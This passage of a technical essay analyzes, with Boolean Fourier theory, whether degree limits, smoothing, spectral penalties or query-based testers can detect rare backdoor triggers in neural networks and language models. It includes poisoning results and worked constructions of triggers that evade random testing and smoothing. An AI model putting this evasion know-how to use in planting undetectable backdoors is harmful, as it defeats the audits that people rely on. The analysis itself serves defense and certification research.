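| Independent bits, rarer value at least 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10¹⁰ |
| Independent tokens, each at least 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 10¹⁰ | 1 in 10²⁵ |
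| Two bits that always agree | 0 | 0 |

Many combinations of features never occur in real data. If no real applicant is both under 18 and retired, an exception for such applicants has degree 2 and probability zero under realistic tests, but an accomplice can still trigger it by ticking both boxes. A correlation is harmless only if it holds for every input the model will receive in use, including those attackers choose.

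A bit that never changes in testing is even more useful to an attacker. Suppose x₁ is 1 throughout testing and −1 after release, perhaps because it records whether a certain date has passed. The attacker can add (1 − x₁) · Δ(x) to the model's score, where Δ is any polynomial of degree at most d − 1. This term is zero in testing and changes the score by 2Δ(x) after release. If the original model has degree at most d, so does the modified one.

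Adding some uniformly random inputs to the tests restores part of the guarantee. If these inputs make up 10% of the tests, any disagreement between two models of degree d has probability at least 0.1 × 2⁻ᵈ, so ten times as many tests are enough as when all inputs are uniformly random.

### What networks learn about regions they never see

Correlated training data can also produce rare failures without an attacker. If the data leave out part of the input space, many functions fit every example but differ on the missing part, and the training method determines which one the network learns. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) studied which one it learns for functions of bits in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*.

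The analysis assumes that the network fits the training region perfectly, and it compares the functions that do by their Fourier weight at each degree. The comparison starts at the highest degree and moves to a lower one only to break a tie. The function with the least weight in this ordering is the min-degree interpolator, and it is always unique.

Abbe and colleagues proved that random features models, which train only a final layer on top of fixed random features, learn the min-degree interpolator when the target function depends on only a few of the input bits. They proved the same for two kinds of linear network in the linear case. In experiments, encoder-only Transformers also tended towards the min-degree interpolator.

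This preference doesn't make the answer correct in the missing region. Suppose the right answer is x₁, but x₁ and x₂ always agree in training. Any function ax₁ + (1 − a)x₂ fits the data, and its Fourier weight is a² + (1 − a)². The weight is smallest at a = ½, so the min-degree interpolator is (x₁ + x₂)/2. When the bits disagree, the interpolator equals exactly 0, so if the model outputs the sign, tiny numerical errors could determine the answer. The right answer and the learned one differ by (x₁ − x₂)/2, which no test with agreeing bits can detect.

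The learned function can also be confidently wrong. In one of Abbe and colleagues' examples, the target is the majority of three votes, each +1 or −1, and the first two voters never both vote −1 in training. The min-degree interpolator is

(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2,

which has degree 2, while the true majority has degree 3. If the first two voters vote −1 and the third votes +1, the majority is −1 but this function returns +1. It is correct on every combination of votes in the training data.

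The min-degree interpolator ignores any bit that is constant during training. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves this by contradiction. If the interpolator depended on bits that always equal 1 in training, replacing those bits with the constant 1 would leave its values on the training data unchanged but move weight to lower degrees, so it could not have been the min-degree interpolator. A network that learns this function therefore can't match any target that depends on the constant bits.

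Whether this is safe depends on what the bit should do. If it records the date and should have no effect, a network trained on clean data will ignore it, so there is no accidental trigger. If it is an emergency stop signal that was off throughout training, the network will also ignore it when it is turned on. An attacker who sets the network's weights directly is not limited to what training tends to produce, and can add any change of the form (1 − x₁) · Δ(x).

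The preference for low degree also depends on the details of training. Abbe and colleagues found that very large learning rates and some other architectures put more weight on higher-degree terms. The preference could fade when the target depended on many bits or when the Transformer used causal masking, which lets each position use only earlier ones and is standard in most language models that generate text. Developers who want to reduce the preference and know that the target has a particular symmetry can add a penalty that favors that symmetry. Such penalties reduced the preference in Abbe and colleagues' first experiments.

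## Do trained neural networks already favor low-degree functions?

Neural networks tend to learn low-degree terms before high-degree ones, and transformers favor functions whose answers rarely change when one input bit flips. This preference doesn't stop networks from learning rare triggers, because it applies to average behavior across inputs, which a rare trigger hardly changes. Large language models also learn triggers that appear in only a tiny share of their training text.

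### Low-degree terms come first

The order of learning is easiest to derive for a random features model. Abbe and colleagues showed that, for suitable activation functions, a random feature's average squared coefficient on a product of k bits scales as n⁻ᵏ, where n is the number of input bits and k is fixed. If the model has very many features and its final layer trains by gradient descent in small steps on all bit strings equally, it fits each product of bits independently of the others. Its error on a product of k bits shrinks as e^(−λt), where t is the training time and λ scales as n⁻ᵏ. With 100 input bits, a degree-2 term therefore takes roughly 100 times as long to learn as a degree-1 term, and a degree-3 term takes roughly 100 times as long as a degree-2 term.

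This order depends on the activation function. If the function simply squares its input, degree-1 terms have no advantage over degree-2 terms.

The corresponding theorem for transformers is weaker. *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (Vasudeva, Fu et al., 2025) analyzes transformers with simplified attention, using an approximation in which training is nearly linear. It proves that λ never increases from one even degree to the next, or from one odd degree to the next. A degree-3 term therefore can't be faster to learn than a degree-1 term. But the theorem doesn't compare degree 1 with degree 2, and under it, terms of all even degrees could be equally fast to learn.

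Abbe and colleagues tested whether transformers tend to learn the min-degree interpolator on 15-bit strings. In one experiment, the target was x₁x₂ − 1.25x₂x₃ + 1.5x₁x₃, but they trained the transformer only on strings where x₁x₂x₃ = 1. The product of any two of these bits then equals the third, so the degree-1 function x₃ − 1.25x₁ + 1.5x₂ fits the training data equally well. On average over ten runs, the transformer learned almost exactly the degree-1 function.

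### Sensitivity and Huang's theorem

Most experiments on transformers measure sensitivity instead of degree. The sensitivity of a yes/no function at an input is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone. The average sensitivity over all inputs is called the total influence, and it can be low only if little of the function's Fourier weight is at high degrees. The total influence is n for the parity of n bits, proportional to √n for majority, and 1 for a function that returns one of its input bits.

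Maximum sensitivity is the largest sensitivity at any input. Huang proved in 2019 that a yes/no function of degree d has maximum sensitivity at least √d, which settled a question that Nisan and Szegedy had raised. So if a function's sensitivity never exceeds s, its degree is at most s². The proof is short:

1. Take a term with d bits and fix all the other bits. The term keeps its coefficient, so the degree is still d, and fixing bits can't increase the sensitivity. It is therefore enough to consider a function f of exactly d bits.
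2. Multiply f by the parity of all d bits to get g. The average of g is the coefficient of f's degree-d term, which is not zero, so g takes one of its two values on more than half of all strings. Call this set of strings H.
3. Two neighboring strings in H have the same value of g but opposite parities, so f gives them different answers. The sensitivity of f at a string in H is therefore the number of its neighbors in H.
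4. Write a matrix A with one row and one column for each string. Entries for neighboring strings are +1 or −1, and all others are 0. Huang showed how to choose the signs so that their product around every square of four strings is −1. Two paths connect any two strings that differ in two bits, and with these signs their contributions to A² cancel. So A² is d times the identity matrix, and the eigenvalues of A are √d and −√d. The diagonal entries of A add up to zero, so each eigenvalue occurs 2^(d−1) times.
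5. The vectors that A multiplies by √d form a space of dimension 2^(d−1), and the vectors that are zero outside H form a space of larger dimension. These dimensions add up to more than 2ᵈ, so some nonzero vector v belongs to both spaces. Let x be the string where v has its largest absolute value. At x, the vector Av has absolute value √d · |v(x)|. But this value is also a sum of terms ±v(y) over the neighbors y of x in H, each no larger than |v(x)|. So x has at least √d neighbors in H.

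The theorem can't be improved in general. The AND of ten ORs, each on ten separate bits, has degree 100 but maximum sensitivity 10.

A limit on maximum sensitivity would protect against rare triggers. If a model should always give the same answer and its sensitivity never exceeds s, the counting argument used for approximate degree shows that any trigger has probability at least 2⁻ˢ. This is a stronger bound than the 2^(−s²) that follows from Huang's theorem and the Schwartz lemma. But the evidence about transformers concerns average sensitivity. A constant model with the twenty-bit trigger added has sensitivity 20 on triggered inputs, 1 on inputs where exactly one bit fails to match, and 0 everywhere else, so its average sensitivity is only 3.8 × 10⁻⁵. A tester would have to find the trigger to observe the maximum.

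### Transformers on random and sparse functions

In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one token at a time. They first measured the average sensitivity of networks with random weights, mostly on 20-bit strings. With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, transformers were much less sensitive than LSTMs. With the starting weights common in practice, both had low sensitivity, but transformers were still less sensitive.

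They then trained transformers and LSTMs on sets of 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels. Sensitivity rose during training, but when the networks fit every label, the transformers' functions were still much less sensitive than the LSTMs'. The transformers' preference for low sensitivity therefore affected their outputs on strings outside the training set but did not stop them from fitting arbitrary labels.

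Given 30,000 examples of 40-bit strings, transformers learned the parity of four hidden bits almost perfectly but failed to learn the parity of all 40 bits. LSTMs learned the 40-bit parity but only memorized the examples of the four-bit one. Transformers could learn the four-bit parity from as few as 2,500 examples, although there are 91,390 ways to choose four bits out of 40. With 1,000 examples, they memorized the data in every run. Bhattamishra and colleagues could not get good results for five hidden bits out of 100.

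A parity is not a rare trigger, but this result shows that a transformer can find a few relevant inputs among many irrelevant ones.

The preference for low sensitivity can also lead to the wrong function. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) argues that it makes transformers less able to learn Boolean functions from inputs that contain random errors. Such errors favor simpler functions, as the twenty-bit trigger illustrates. If each bit of a uniformly random string is recorded wrongly with probability 5%, and the recorded string matches the pattern, the original string matched it with probability only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The best guess is then to ignore the trigger. Noisy data might therefore suppress some accidental triggers, but an attacker can keep errors out of his own training examples.

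The evidence for real text is mixed. Bhattamishra and colleagues did not find that transformers consistently learned low-sensitivity functions on two sentiment-classification datasets. Vasudeva and colleagues found that transformers were less sensitive than LSTMs on language tasks, measuring sensitivity by adding a little random noise to the numerical representation of one token at a time. The result may depend on how one extends the definition of sensitivity from bits to text.

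Vasudeva and colleagues also tested whether low sensitivity simply means using few tokens. They trained a one-layer attention model on sequences whose label could be determined either from a special token for that label or from which of two groups of ordinary tokens was more numerous. The model relied on the special token when it appeared three times, in which case replacing any one token could not change an answer based on it. When the special token appeared only once and the majority among the ordinary tokens was large, the model relied on the majority instead. If this carries over to larger models, an attacker could repeat a trigger token to make a model that prefers low sensitivity more likely to use it.

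### Why sensitive transformers are fragile

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the preference to how transformers combine information. Attention takes a weighted average over the input positions, so flipping one of n input bits typically changes the result by about 1/n. To compute parity, the network must make this small change reverse its answer. It can do so with very large weights or with layer normalization, which divides the numbers at each position by their spread and so greatly magnifies small differences when the spread is close to zero.

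Hahn and Rofin proved that if the weights stay bounded, the average squared magnification must grow at least in proportion to the average sensitivity divided by (√n · log n). For parity, this is √n/log n. Magnification this large requires a spread close to zero, which occurs only when many numbers nearly cancel. Almost any small change to the weights disturbs the cancellation, so the magnification falls and the network no longer computes parity. The weights that compute a sensitive function therefore sit in sharp, isolated minima of the training loss, which gradient descent has difficulty finding.

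Their main theorem measures sharpness as the average squared change in the output when the weights move a small distance in a random direction. It assumes the network's width, the number of values it stores at each position, is more than 12 times its number of layers. For a transformer with ±1 outputs and very long inputs, the sharpness is then at least the average sensitivity divided by the input length n, minus a term that shrinks exponentially with width. For parity this lower bound is close to 1, however small the change to the weights. For majority the ratio is about 1/√n, which goes to zero as n grows, so the theorem gives no useful bound.

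In experiments on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, the sharpness of transformers trained on parity rose steadily with input length. Sharpness was orders of magnitude lower, and hardly rose, for transformers trained on majority, the first bit or the mean of all bits.

Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible 10-bit strings, labeled by a random function. The transformers learned functions with lower average sensitivity than the true ones, especially with the smallest training sets. New transformers trained on all 1,024 strings ended in flatter regions of the loss when they fit the learned functions than when they fit the true ones.

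This mechanism doesn't stop a transformer from learning a rare trigger. For the twenty-bit trigger in an otherwise constant model, the average sensitivity divided by n is at most 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ and falls as the input gets longer, so the theorem doesn't require a sharp minimum. The theorem describes the shape of the loss rather than the path that training takes, and it covers only networks that read the whole input at once and produce a single output, which excludes language models that generate text.

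A transformer can avoid the difficulty, even for parity, by writing out intermediate steps. It writes the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on. Each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit, so its sensitivity stays bounded. With this method, Hahn and Rofin found low sharpness even at lengths around 300. A language model that writes out its reasoning could therefore compute a high-degree function through a series of low-degree steps.

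Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, studied how sensitivity varies between inputs, not only its average. They proved that a transformer with random weights almost certainly has some strings with sensitivity 0 once the inputs are long enough. If the network is wide enough for its depth, the minimum number of such strings grows as a power of the input length. Almost every choice of weights therefore fails to compute functions with no such strings, such as parity, on sufficiently long inputs.

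A constant model with a twenty-bit trigger easily meets this requirement, because 99.998% of input strings have sensitivity 0. The requirement also differs from low degree, because it excludes the function that returns the first bit. That function has degree 1, but flipping the first bit always changes its output. But in experiments, transformers reliably learned this function at moderate lengths, so the theorem may not apply to the lengths used in practice.

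Kövér and colleagues have a stronger result for transformers whose layer normalization adds a fixed positive constant to the variance to avoid division by zero. On sufficiently long inputs, such a network can't compute any nonconstant function with a fixed margin. This would rule out rare triggers, but also every useful yes/no function, so it has little bearing on models that work at their actual input lengths.

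### Fourier expansions of language models

*SPEX* (2025) and *ProxySPEX* (2025) apply Boolean Fourier analysis to large language models. They divide one prompt into parts, such as words, then mask different combinations and record how the output changes. Each part acts as a bit, present or masked, so the output has a Fourier expansion over these bits. A degree-1 term gives the effect of one part on its own, and a degree-2 term gives an interaction between two parts.

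A prompt with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, which is too many to test separately. One earlier method could handle only about 20 parts. *SPEX* scales to about 1,000 by searching for a small number of large Fourier coefficients. *ProxySPEX* fits decision trees to the masked outputs and calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients, using the observation that when a large group of parts interacts, smaller groups within it usually interact too. *ProxySPEX* reproduces the model's outputs about 20% more faithfully than methods that score each part separately, and it needs a tenth as many model runs as *SPEX*.

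These methods depend on the expansion having few important terms, so their success suggests that a few interactions explain much of how masking parts of an ordinary prompt changes a language model's output.

But each expansion describes only masked versions of one prompt. If the prompt lacks a trigger's words, so do all its masked versions, and the trigger doesn't affect any coefficient. If the prompt contains a three-word trigger, masking each word with probability ½ leaves the trigger intact one time in eight, so its effect should be easy to see. An AND has nonzero coefficients on every subset of its inputs, which is the pattern *ProxySPEX* is designed to find. The methods could therefore help explain why a known prompt produces strange behavior, but they can't find a trigger from prompts that lack it.

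### How small a behavior can a fit detect?

Suppose someone fitted a low-degree polynomial to a model's behavior on all uniformly random inputs, not just on masked versions of one prompt. If the model's answers are ±1 and equally common, the fit's mean-square error equals the share of variance it leaves unexplained. The table compares this error with the weight added by planting the twenty-bit trigger (at most 3.8 × 10⁻⁶). The last column gives the trigger probability at which the changed answers alone would have weight equal to the error.

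| Variance explained | Unexplained weight | Multiple of the trigger's weight | Trigger probability with this weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | 26,000 | 1 in 40 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 2,600 | 1 in 400 |
| 99.99% | 10⁻⁴ | 26 | 1 in 40,000 |
| 99.9999% | 10⁻⁶ | 0.26 | 1 in 4 million |

The last fit is accurate enough to rule out the twenty-bit trigger in principle, if the polynomial itself doesn't include it. But measuring that accuracy requires a sample, and a sample of 100,000 random inputs has only about a 9% chance of containing a triggered input. If it contains none, the measured accuracy is the same with or without the trigger.

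*SPEX* describes it as an advantage that small noisy changes in a function remain small in its Fourier expansion. This makes the method robust to noise, but it also makes a change to very few answers look like noise.

### Large models learn rare triggers

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The number of malicious documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly constant across this range. The largest training set was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so the malicious share of the data could fall by a similar factor without the attack failing. They found the same pattern when they planted backdoors during fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model.

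This is compatible with a preference for low-degree functions. A function that detects a trigger phrase of a few tokens has low degree if each token counts as one input, no matter how rare the phrase is. It is also easier to learn than a parity over the same number of tokens, because each token of the phrase gives some evidence that the trigger is present.

An attacker also changes the training distribution. Suppose that 0.1% of the spam filter's training messages contain the twenty-bit pattern and the rest are uniformly random. The covariance between the trigger and each matching bit is then about 0.001, compared with about 0.000001 if all the messages were uniformly random. This makes the training signal from each bit about a thousand times stronger, although the trigger is still just as rare in uniformly random test messages.

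The preference for low-degree functions could still make accidental triggers less likely when they don't reduce training error. But a function without a planted trigger gives wrong answers on the attacker's examples, so further training can reduce the error by adding the trigger, even if the resulting function has a higher degree.

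## Can low degree be enforced in a network, or certified?

A network that only adds and multiplies, with few layers of multiplication, has a low exact degree whatever its weights are. Training penalties and averaging over random noise make a network only approximately low-degree. No practical number of queries can confirm that a model's exact degree is low, so confirming it requires inspecting how the model is built.

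### Penalties on Fourier coefficients

Researchers have already trained networks with penalties on their Boolean Fourier coefficients, mainly to predict the effects of genetic mutations. Each input bit records whether a mutation is present, and a degree-3 term represents an interaction among three mutations. Laboratories can measure only a small share of the possible combinations, so a network without the penalty tends to overfit.

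Aghazadeh, Nisonoff and colleagues (2021) added the spectral norm to the training loss in *Epistatic Net allows the sparse spectral regularization of deep neural networks*. At every training step, their method runs the network on all 2ⁿ inputs and computes every coefficient with the fast Walsh–Hadamard transform, which takes about n · 2ⁿ operations. The penalty favors functions with few large terms, but it applies equally to terms of every degree. In one test, two variants of a fluorescent protein differed at 13 sites, which gives 8,192 combinations. With the penalty, the network needed as little as a third of the training data to reach the same accuracy as it did without the penalty.

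This method becomes impractical beyond about 25 bits. For longer inputs, Aghazadeh and colleagues estimate the largest coefficients from a sample of inputs and pull the network towards the function those coefficients define. For a protein region encoded as 80 bits, they sampled 215,040 of the 2⁸⁰ possible inputs and still improved the network's predictions.

Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2023), in *A Scalable Walsh-Hadamard Regularizer to Overcome the Low-degree Spectral Bias*, use hashing to avoid computing 2ⁿ coefficients. Their method, HashWH, works as follows:

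1. Draw b random strings of n bits, with b much smaller than n, and combine them by exclusive-or in all 2ᵇ possible ways.
2. Run the network on these 2ᵇ inputs. The parity of a set S on a combined string is the product of its parities on the strings that went into it. Two sets with the same parities on all b original strings therefore have the same parity on every combined string, and these inputs can't tell them apart.
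3. Apply the Walsh–Hadamard transform to the 2ᵇ outputs. Each result is the sum of the coefficients of all the sets that look alike, which form a "bucket".
4. Add the absolute values of the 2ᵇ bucket totals to the training loss.

With 80 bits and b = 10, a step takes 1,024 runs of the network instead of about 1.2 × 10²⁴. Any two sets fall into the same bucket with probability 2⁻ᵇ, and if their coefficients are large and have opposite signs, they can cancel. HashWH therefore draws new strings at every step.

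Gorji and colleagues wanted networks to learn more high-degree terms. They trained a five-layer network on 200 examples of ten-bit functions with five equally large terms, of degrees 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the network failed to learn the high-degree terms and added low-degree terms that the target didn't contain. The HashWH penalty reduced both errors. They also tested it on three protein datasets and one about tuning graphics processors, with 13 to 236 input bits and at most 2,000 training examples. Networks trained with the penalty predicted better than an unpenalized network on nearly all of them. For two of the datasets, they fitted a Fourier expansion with few terms and then deleted some of those terms. Deleting the terms with the smallest coefficients did less harm than deleting the same number of highest-degree terms.

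### Would a penalty register a trigger?

Adding a trigger to an otherwise constant model raises its full spectral norm from 1 to almost 3, however rare the trigger is. A large enough penalty on the norm can therefore keep the network from learning the trigger. Suppose the right answer is always +1, but an attacker puts the trigger in a share p of the training examples and labels them −1. The loss is the squared error plus λ times the spectral norm. If the network lowers its output by t on triggered inputs, their contribution to the error falls from 4p to p(2 − t)², but the penalty rises by about λt. The total is smallest at t = 2 − λ/(2p), and the answer changes sign only if t is above 1. So if training finds the minimum, the trigger doesn't affect the decision when λ is above 2p, which is 0.002 for p = 0.1%. The same penalty would also remove a legitimate exception that was equally common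 in the training data.

But the full norm is computable only for inputs of about 25 bits or fewer. A developer who can run a network on all 33.6 million 25-bit inputs can look for bad answers directly.

HashWH's penalty registers a trigger only if one of the 2ᵇ sampled inputs satisfies it. Otherwise the outputs, and therefore all the bucket totals, are the same as without the trigger. With b = 10, the twenty-bit trigger appears in about one step in 1,024. When it does, the penalty for an otherwise constant model jumps from 1 to 2.996. This would happen about 100 times in 100,000 training steps, but a forty-bit trigger would have only about one chance in 10,700 of appearing at all. The penalty can therefore miss rare triggers for the same reason random testing does, although training involves far more samples than most tests.

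The sampled version of Epistatic Net has the same limit. It also keeps only the largest coefficients, whereas a rare trigger consists of many tiny ones.

Neither method targets high degrees, but a developer could do so without any transform by using noise. As in the proof of the level-k inequality, draw a random input x and a noisy copy y that keeps each bit with probability ρ. Half the average squared difference between f(x) and f(y) equals

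Σ (1 − ρ^|S|) · f̂(S)².

This follows from expanding the square, since the average of f(x)f(y) is Σ ρ^|S| f̂(S)². At ρ = 0.9, the penalty includes 10% of the weight at degree 1, 41% at degree 5 and 88% at degree 20. Computing it takes only two runs of the network per sample. But a rare trigger barely changes it, as with any other limit on high-degree weight.

### Networks with a known degree

A developer can instead build a network that can't exceed a given degree. In a bilinear layer, each unit computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them. If the inputs are bits, the result has degree at most 2. A second layer multiplies two such results, so the degree can reach 4, and L layers can reach 2ᴸ. This limit holds for all weights, including those an attacker chooses.

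The table gives the Schwartz lemma's guarantees when the model and the intended function both have at most this degree. As before, the inputs are uniformly random bits and the tester compares exact scores.

| Quadratic layers | Highest degree | Rarest possible disagreement | Random tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 in 4 | 17 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 in 16 | 72 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 in 256 | about 1,200 |
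| 4 | 16 | 1 in 65,536 | about 302,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 1 in 4.3 billion | about 20 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 in 2¹⁰²⁴ | about 10³⁰⁹ |

An attacker can use the full degree with few multiplications. The first layer multiplies the factors (1 + aᵢxᵢ)/2 of a pattern in pairs, the second multiplies those products in pairs, and so on, so five layers compute the AND of 32 bits with 31 multiplications. The guarantee is therefore useful only up to about four quadratic layers, and modern language models have dozens.

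Bilinear layers can perform nearly as well as standard feed-forward layers in small language models. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) used them as the feed-forward layers of six-layer transformers with about 30 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. After the same number of passes through the data, the bilinear model reached a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for a model using SwiGLU, a common choice in current models. The SwiGLU model needed 6% fewer passes to reach the bilinear model's final loss. With equal training time, the losses were almost the same, at 1.337 for the bilinear model and 1.336 for SwiGLU.

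They also converted an existing model, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama. SwiGLU multiplies two weighted sums after passing one of them through a smooth curve. They gradually straightened this curve during further training. After 400 million tokens, the loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained on the same data without the change, and the gap was still shrinking.

A bilinear layer also lets researchers find some rare behavior from its weights. Each output is a quadratic function of the inputs, so a symmetric matrix describes it completely. Pearce and colleagues split such matrices into their eigenvectors, which show the input patterns that affect the output most. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, these patterns showed that the model had overfitted to pixels near the edge of the image. The researchers then built a mask that made the model misread digits, using only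 pixels that were active in less than 1% of images. They computed the mask from the weights, without running the model.

This becomes harder with depth because the number of polynomial terms grows exponentially, as a comment on *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, a post about fully bilinear transformers, points out. With 1,000 input bits, a model with four quadratic layers can have about 4 × 10³⁴ terms. Its degree is easy to bound, but its expansion is too long for anyone to read.

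### Softmax and normalization

Pearce and colleagues changed only the feed-forward layers. Their language models still contain softmax attention and normalization, either of which can produce a very high degree.

Layer normalization subtracts the mean from the numbers at a position and divides them by their spread. Suppose a position holds only the two numbers v and −v. Their mean is 0 and their spread is |v|, so normalization turns v into its sign. If v is a degree-1 score that is positive only when 1,000 bits all match a pattern, the result is the AND of those matches in ±1 form, which has degree 1,000. The small constant that practical versions add before dividing barely changes this result.

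Softmax attention divides the exponential of each attention score by the sum of all the exponentials. Let i be the number of bits that don't match the pattern, and suppose one position scores −20i and another scores −10. The first position then receives 99.995% of the attention if every bit matches and at most 0.005% otherwise. A single attention step can therefore detect a pattern of any length.

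A model can avoid this by using linear attention, which multiplies a query, a key and a value without softmax and so triples the degree. The bilinear transformer in *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning* (2025) alternates linear attention with bilinear feed-forward layers. Each pair can multiply the degree by six, so two pairs allow degree 36 and four allow 1,296.

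If a developer replaces softmax with a polynomial of degree P in each attention score, one attention layer has degree at most 3P + 1, according to *On the Expressivity of Selective State-Space Layers* (2025). This bound applies to the deployed model only if it also uses the polynomial. A model that only approximates the polynomial on typical inputs has no guarantee on rare ones.

Some experiments suggest that models can do without softmax at little cost:

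- *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* describes language models with 500 million parameters that use bilinear layers and replace softmax attention. They needed about 4% more batches of data to match the loss of ordinary models. The author's own estimate, which allows for several caveats, ranges from 15% worse to 10% better.
- *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (2025) expands the exponentials into a series of powers and replaces the sum in the denominator with a norm. Models of about 300 million parameters with this norm matched ordinary softmax attention closely. But dividing by a norm is not a polynomial operation either.
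- *LENS* (2026) replaces every softmax and layer normalization with a tiny trained network and recovers most of the original performance on image classification and language modeling. It does not claim that these small networks are polynomials.

The results suggest that a competitive polynomial transformer may be possible, but they don't show that a shallow one is. The models in these results are deep enough that their degree limit would barely constrain how they respond to rare triggers.

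### Averaging over noisy inputs

Smoothing leaves the network unchanged and averages its outputs over noisy copies of the input. O'Donnell calls this averaging the noise operator. It multiplies a term of degree j by ρʲ, so the term's weight is multiplied by ρ²ʲ. At ρ = 0.9, less than 1% of the weight at degree 22 or above remains. But every nonzero coefficient stays nonzero, so the exact degree doesn't change.

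If x matches a k-bit pattern, each of those bits still matches in y with probability (1 + ρ)/2. Smoothing therefore lowers the trigger's value on matching inputs from 1 to ((1 + ρ)/2)ᵏ. At ρ = 0.9, this is 0.77 for five bits and 0.36 for twenty.

Suppose a model should always return +1 but returns −1 when the trigger is present. On a triggered input, the smoothed output is 1 − 2 × 0.77, or about −0.55, for the five-bit trigger and about +0.28 for the twenty-bit one. Taking the sign of the smoothed output therefore removes the twenty-bit trigger but not the five-bit one. The longest trigger that remains has 13 bits, and about 38,000 random tests would find it with 99% probability. Smoothing thus removes the long triggers that testing would miss, but estimating each smoothed output to within 0.1 with 99% confidence takes about 1,060 runs of the model.

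Smoothing works only if the trigger requires an exact match. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) points out that an attacker can corrupt the model's answers on a whole neighborhood of the chosen input while hardly changing its overall accuracy. Smoothing then averages over wrong answers.

For example, suppose the trigger holds whenever at least 900 of 1,000 bits match a secret string. A uniformly random input satisfies this with probability about 7 × 10⁻¹⁶², so random testing has almost no chance of finding it. At ρ = 0.9, a noisy copy of the secret string has about 50 mismatches on average, and the probability of more than 100 is at most about one in a billion. Smoothing therefore barely changes the trigger's value at the secret string.

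This is consistent with the small-set expansion theorem, which applies to a triggered input chosen at random. Here, the theorem implies that such an input has at most about a three-in-a-billion chance of still being triggered after noise. A random triggered input almost always has close to 900 matches, and noise lowers that to about 860. The attacker instead uses the secret string, which is at the center of the set.

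### Testing for juntas and low degree

A property tester queries a function on a small number of inputs to check whether it belongs to a class, such as the k-juntas. It must accept any function in the class with high probability, and reject with high probability any function that differs from every member of the class on at least a fraction ε of inputs. It may accept or reject any other function.

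A simple junta tester starts with an empty list of relevant bits. It draws a random string x and a string y that agrees with x on the listed bits and is random elsewhere. If the model answers x and y differently, the tester changes x into y in stages, each time halving the set of positions that could be responsible, until it finds a single bit whose flip changes the answer. It adds that bit to the list. If the list reaches k + 1 bits, the model is not a k-junta.

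Suppose the model differs from every k-junta on at least a fraction ε of inputs, and the list has at most k bits. Let h be the function that gives the model's more common answer for each setting of the listed bits. Since h depends only on those bits, it is a k-junta, so the model disagrees with it on at least a fraction ε of inputs. On each of those inputs, redrawing the unlisted bits changes the model's answer with probability at least 1/2. So each pair reveals a new relevant bit with probability at least ε/2.

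The argument holds for any distribution of x, as long as the tester redraws the unlisted bits uniformly. The tester is therefore distribution-free, meaning it works when ε is measured under an unknown distribution that the tester can only sample from. If x is uniformly random, the probability is at least ε, because either string can be the one with the less common answer.

For 1,000 input bits, k = 10 and ε = 1%, the tester needs about 4,100 queries for 99% confidence with uniform inputs and about 8,100 in the distribution-free case. With more elaborate testers, the number of queries doesn't depend on the number of input bits. Blais showed in 2009 that a number of queries proportional to k log k + k/ε is enough for uniform inputs. In the distribution-free case, a 2018 tester by Chen, Liu and colleagues needed about k²/ε queries, and Bshouty reduced this to about k/ε in 2019, ignoring logarithmic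 factors.

None of these testers can reliably detect a trigger too rare to sample. An attacker could take an honest model, pick one of the 2²⁰ patterns on twenty bits at random, and change the answer on every input that matches it. When a tester runs on the honest model, each query matches the attacker's pattern with probability 2⁻²⁰, so q queries include a match with probability at most q · 2⁻²⁰. If none matches, the altered model gives the same answers to the same queries, and the tester reaches the same verdict. The trigger therefore affects the result at most 0.4% of the time with 4,100 queries, and at most 0.8% with 8,100. The argument applies to every method that only queries the model, even if it chooses each query based on earlier answers. Such a method needs about a million queries to notice the trigger with 99% probability.

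Goldwasser and colleagues describe a tester by Arora and others for low-degree polynomials over the real numbers. It accepts a function that is close to some low-degree polynomial at every point, and rejects one that is far from all such polynomials under the test distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the acceptance condition already assumes there are no backdoored points. A model that is close to a low-degree polynomial except on a rare trigger meets neither condition, so the tester's guarantee doesn't cover it.

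Exact degree is even harder to confirm. Flipping a yes/no model's answer on a single input shifts every Fourier coefficient up or down by 2^(1−n). If the model had degree below n, it now has degree n. So even after querying all but one of the 2ⁿ inputs, a tester can't be certain that the degree is low.

### What an inspector has to check

An exact limit on a model's degree, or on the number of inputs it uses, must come from the model's structure. Bounding the degree requires counting layers of multiplication or measuring the depth of a decision tree, and bounding the number of inputs requires checking which ones are connected. Both are much easier than understanding what the weights do.

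Once an inspector has confirmed the structure, queries become far more informative. If a tester finds no disagreement on about 1,200 random inputs, he can be 99% confident that a model with three quadratic layers matches a reference of the same degree on every input. For an unrestricted model, the same result would show only that the two probably disagree on fewer than one input in 256.

The inspection has to cover everything between the raw input and the score. A preprocessing step that checks for a twenty-bit pattern could add a trigger to a degree-2 network. The inspector must also confirm that the inspected model is the one in use. If the benefits office can only submit applications to a vendor's server, it can't verify either point from the scores it gets back.

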